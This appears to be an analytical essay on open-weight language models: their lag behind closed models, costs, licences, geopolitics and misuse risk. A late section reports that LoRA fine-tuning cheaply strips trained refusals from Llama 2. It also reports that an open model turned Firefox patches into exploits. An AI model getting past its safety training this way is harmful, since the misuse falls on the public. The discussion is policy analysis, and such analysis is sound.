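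DR-Tulu2-4B has 4 billion parameters. Its developers trained it from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating another model's outputs. It averages 49.3 on ten tests of research in general web search, finance and science, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times the size of DR-Tulu2-4B, scores less than a point higher than it. A small model can therefore compete with a much larger one on a narrow kind of task, especially when it can look up facts that it has no room to store.

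### A Swahili model for mothers in Kenya

Organisations outside AI research can adapt models too. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service that pregnant women and new mothers use to ask about their health. Many write in Swahili, which Llama 2 handled badly. In 2023 Jacaranda added 20,000 Swahili word pieces to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B and trained it further on about 320 million tokens of Swahili. Jacaranda developed the resulting model, UlizaLlama, to help the service's staff answer questions.

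One training pass through that text takes about nine H100-hours, or $23, by the usual formula. A charity that runs a health helpline will spend far more on the people who collect the text, check the answers and deal with emergencies. Jacaranda knew what mothers ask and which answers are safe in Kenya, and Meta had already paid to develop the model's other abilities.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

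The quality of an adapted model depends a lot on the model it started from. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models by the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The measure uses the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as the open model, and counted the days since.

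| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Days behind when the weights came out | Days behind on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 | 177 |

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it, so its size depends on when it is measured. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. These lags did not shrink steadily. They also understate how far open models trail the laboratories' best work, because companies may reach a score privately before they release a model.

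Epoch AI estimates from its own index that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

Amazon (2026) found a similar split when it released Ergo. It tested several models on public benchmarks and on private tasks from its own businesses:

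| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Muse Spark Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| GDPval-AA (public, office work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 78.7 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AI SWE (private, programming) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
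| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

The first four models are open-weight and the last two are closed. Kimi and Ergo beat both closed models on DeepSWE but trail them by 15 points or more on the private programming tasks. Their developers may have tuned them for public tests, or their training text may have contained the questions. The private tasks may also be harder, since the open models do badly on the public science test too. Amazon chose the private tasks and had a motive to favour Ergo, so Ergo's lead over Kimi on them needs outside confirmation. Amazon had no such motive to favour its competitors' closed models.

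Open models match closed ones in everyday office tasks but are far behind in long, difficult projects. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead through reinforcement learning based directly on user feedback, which a developer cannot collect from people who run its model on their own machines.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American releases

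Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. At launch it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points below the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

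American companies released several large models in 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a Meta model with 816 billion parameters, released in October. Less than seven weeks later, on 1 December, Amazon released a larger model, Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, is weaker but more open. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, report that Nvidia published the vast majority of its training data, as it had for the other Nemotron models. Nvidia also replaced its own licence with OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for model weights and data. Researchers can therefore study much of what went into a model of this size, but Amazon's results suggest that Nemotron 3 Ultra is a poor base for a programming agent.

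Smaller companies contribute too. Poolside announced that open weights were now its default. Zyphra, which trains on AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's, released a preview model that uses 4 billion of its 74 billion parameters on each token.

### What it takes to run a very large model

A model has to fit in memory before it can answer anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the size of its weights as 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 at 4 bits. The same calculation for the other models gives:

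| Model | Parameters | Used on each token | Weights at 4 bits | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB | 7 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 408 GB | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 275 GB | 4 |

Rounding parameters to 4 bits can reduce accuracy, and the chips also need memory for the text being processed. For Kimi, a team would probably rent three machines with eight H100s each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that comes to $1,440 a day, or more than $500,000 a year. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of output through its API, so $1,440 would buy 144 million tokens. A small charity will rarely need that many in a day, so the API is cheaper, but using it means sending data to Moonshot and accepting whatever price the company sets. The charity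 can also choose another firm that hosts the model.

Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes. The computers must read about 42 gigabytes of weights for every token, and each can read 1,200 gigabytes a second. If they take turns, they can produce at most 29 tokens a second, which is enough for one person but not for a busy public service.

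Full fine-tuning takes far more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, Kimi would need about 45 terabytes, the memory of about 560 H100s. That is why the projects above adapted models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Small teams can still use very large open models as teachers for smaller ones.

### Who decides what gets released

The supply of open models can change quickly. Meta's Llama models were the usual starting point for open projects in 2023 and 2024, including UlizaLlama and Tülu 3, but Meta then kept its first Muse Spark models closed. It returned to open release in October 2026, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026), but kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

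A company that stops releasing models cannot take back the old ones, so projects built on them keep working. But these projects fall further behind newer models every month, and a team that switches to another company's model has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

Companies have different reasons to release weights. Brand and Lambert point out that Alibaba uses its open models to sell its closed ones and that Nvidia gains when more people want GPUs. Amazon has optimised Ergo for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Nvidia's motive is likely to last as long as it sells most of the chips, but a company that hopes to earn money from the model itself may stop releasing weights once the model is good enough to sell.

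Several Chinese companies have tightened their licences for that reason. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) explains that under Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Internal use is exempt. Alibaba set a similar limit for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but kept a permissive licence for the 27-billion-parameter version. MiniMax banned all commercial use of one model, then allowed it below $20 million for the next. DeepSeek and Z.ai kept the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

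These limits hardly affect non-profits directly, since few sell access to models or earn $20 million. They matter more to the cloud companies that host open models for customers without chips. Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30 per cent of the revenue from such hosting, and hosts could pass that cost on through higher prices.

Companies also choose how much to release. Alibaba did not release the pretrained version of Qwen 3 32B, so SERA had to start from a model that Alibaba had already post-trained. Most companies also withhold their training data.

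### Limits on distillation and on Chinese models

Small teams rely on large models as teachers, and developers of closed models try to prevent this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing one. Shen and colleagues add that closed providers often hide a model's full reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy, and may change a model without warning. They chose the open-weight GLM models as SERA's teachers partly to avoid these problems.

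Open-weight licences can restrict distillation too. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using its outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama", a rule that also applied to models built on Llama's weights. The Allen Institute therefore named its model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B.

Closed developers have a reasonable case against competitors copying their outputs, because the copier benefits from research it did not pay for, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. But a company with many accounts can hide such copying better than a university that publishes its methods, so a strict ban would probably work best against the teams that pose the least commercial threat.

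Government policy is also a risk, because many of the best open models are Chinese. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for leading American open models that could become standards abroad. China's government backed open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan the following month. But it has controlled exports of some AI technology since 2020, so the supply of Chinese weights depends partly on its consent.

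A team that runs a Chinese model on its own machines does not send data to China. The model may still avoid certain political subjects or contain a hidden flaw that is hard to rule out without the training data. American non-profits would find it hard to do without these models. SERA and DR Tulu 2 both started from Qwen, and Olmo 3 was trained on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models. If the US government barred Chinese models from research it funds, the Allen Institute would have to find other models to build on and to generate training answers. Ergo and Muse Spark Open make that easier than it was a year ago, but both are weaker than Kimi and too large for a small team to fully fine-tune.

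### Do open weights reduce the large firms' power?

In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that open models mostly do not reduce large firms' advantages. They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that it does not give them the computing power, data and skilled labour to build one, or a way to reach millions of customers. The same few companies still control all of these, so people who build on an open model still depend on those companies.

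They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. When outsiders build on a firm's tools, they fix faults, train future employees and make the firm's way of working the standard, all for free. Most researchers build models in PyTorch, which began at Meta. Firms can also cite their open releases when they ask lawmakers not to regulate them.

Much of the evidence since then fits this argument. SERA cost $2,000 only because Alibaba had already done work worth thousands of times as much. People can download Muse Spark Open through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and customise it with PyTorch. Under the new licences, companies also claim a share of the revenue once another business grows large enough.

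Brand and Lambert see a growing variety of companies releasing models, with each new report reusing methods and data from others' releases. They think restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a select few. But most of the new entrants are still companies with investors, so the growing variety is evidence of more competition between firms and only indirectly of more power for non-profits.

A stronger reply is that open models make their users more independent. Jacaranda can keep running UlizaLlama whatever Meta does next, and no supplier can raise its price, read the mothers' messages or shut the model down. Customers who do not want to run a model themselves can choose among several hosts. An Interconnects article says that costs fall very sharply once a permissively licensed model can do a given task. It also says that the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks,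 which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

Widder, Whittaker and West are right about who can build leading models, but their argument is weaker on who controls a finished one. For a helpline or a small newsroom, control over a good enough model may matter more than the ability to build a better one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to releasing powerful models is that some people will misuse them and the developer can do nothing about it. A company that offers a model through an API can refuse requests, close accounts and correct faults. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. Criminals can also easily remove the refusals trained into a model by using LoRA, the same technique that lets charities adapt models cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used it to strip most refusals from the 70-billion-parameter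 Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and less than $200.

Software security gives the clearest recent example. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing only one click from the victim. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a cost on the order of $1,000.

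Developers have tried to make their releases safer. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met its internal limits for release, but the training is vulnerable to the same attack as Llama 2's. Moonshot went further and removed material about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It is hard to get knowledge out of a model that never learned it, though general programming skill may still supply some of what an attacker needs.

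Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure how much danger open models add to what people could already do with search engines, closed models or their own skill. They found that few studies had done so. In the Firefox case, experts could already write such attacks, but a model makes them cheaper and lets less skilled people produce them. Browser makers can respond by delivering repairs sooner and by using the same models to find the faults first.

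The delay between closed and open models also gives defenders some warning. If closed models gain a dangerous ability three months or more before open ones, companies can use that time to repair their systems. But hospitals and small businesses often take longer than that to update their software, and nobody can protect a population against a new disease in three months. The delay is therefore more useful against hacking than against help with biological weapons.

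Brand and Lambert think attempts to ban open models are futile. That is plausible for models already in circulation and for small ones, which thousands of groups can train. Only a few companies can build a model with a trillion parameters, so governments could regulate those releases if they agreed to. An American rule alone would stop releases by Amazon and Meta but not by Moonshot, and small teams would then depend even more on Chinese models. Nearly all the projects described here could continue under a rule that covered only the largest models, because they use models with 70 billion parameters or fewer.
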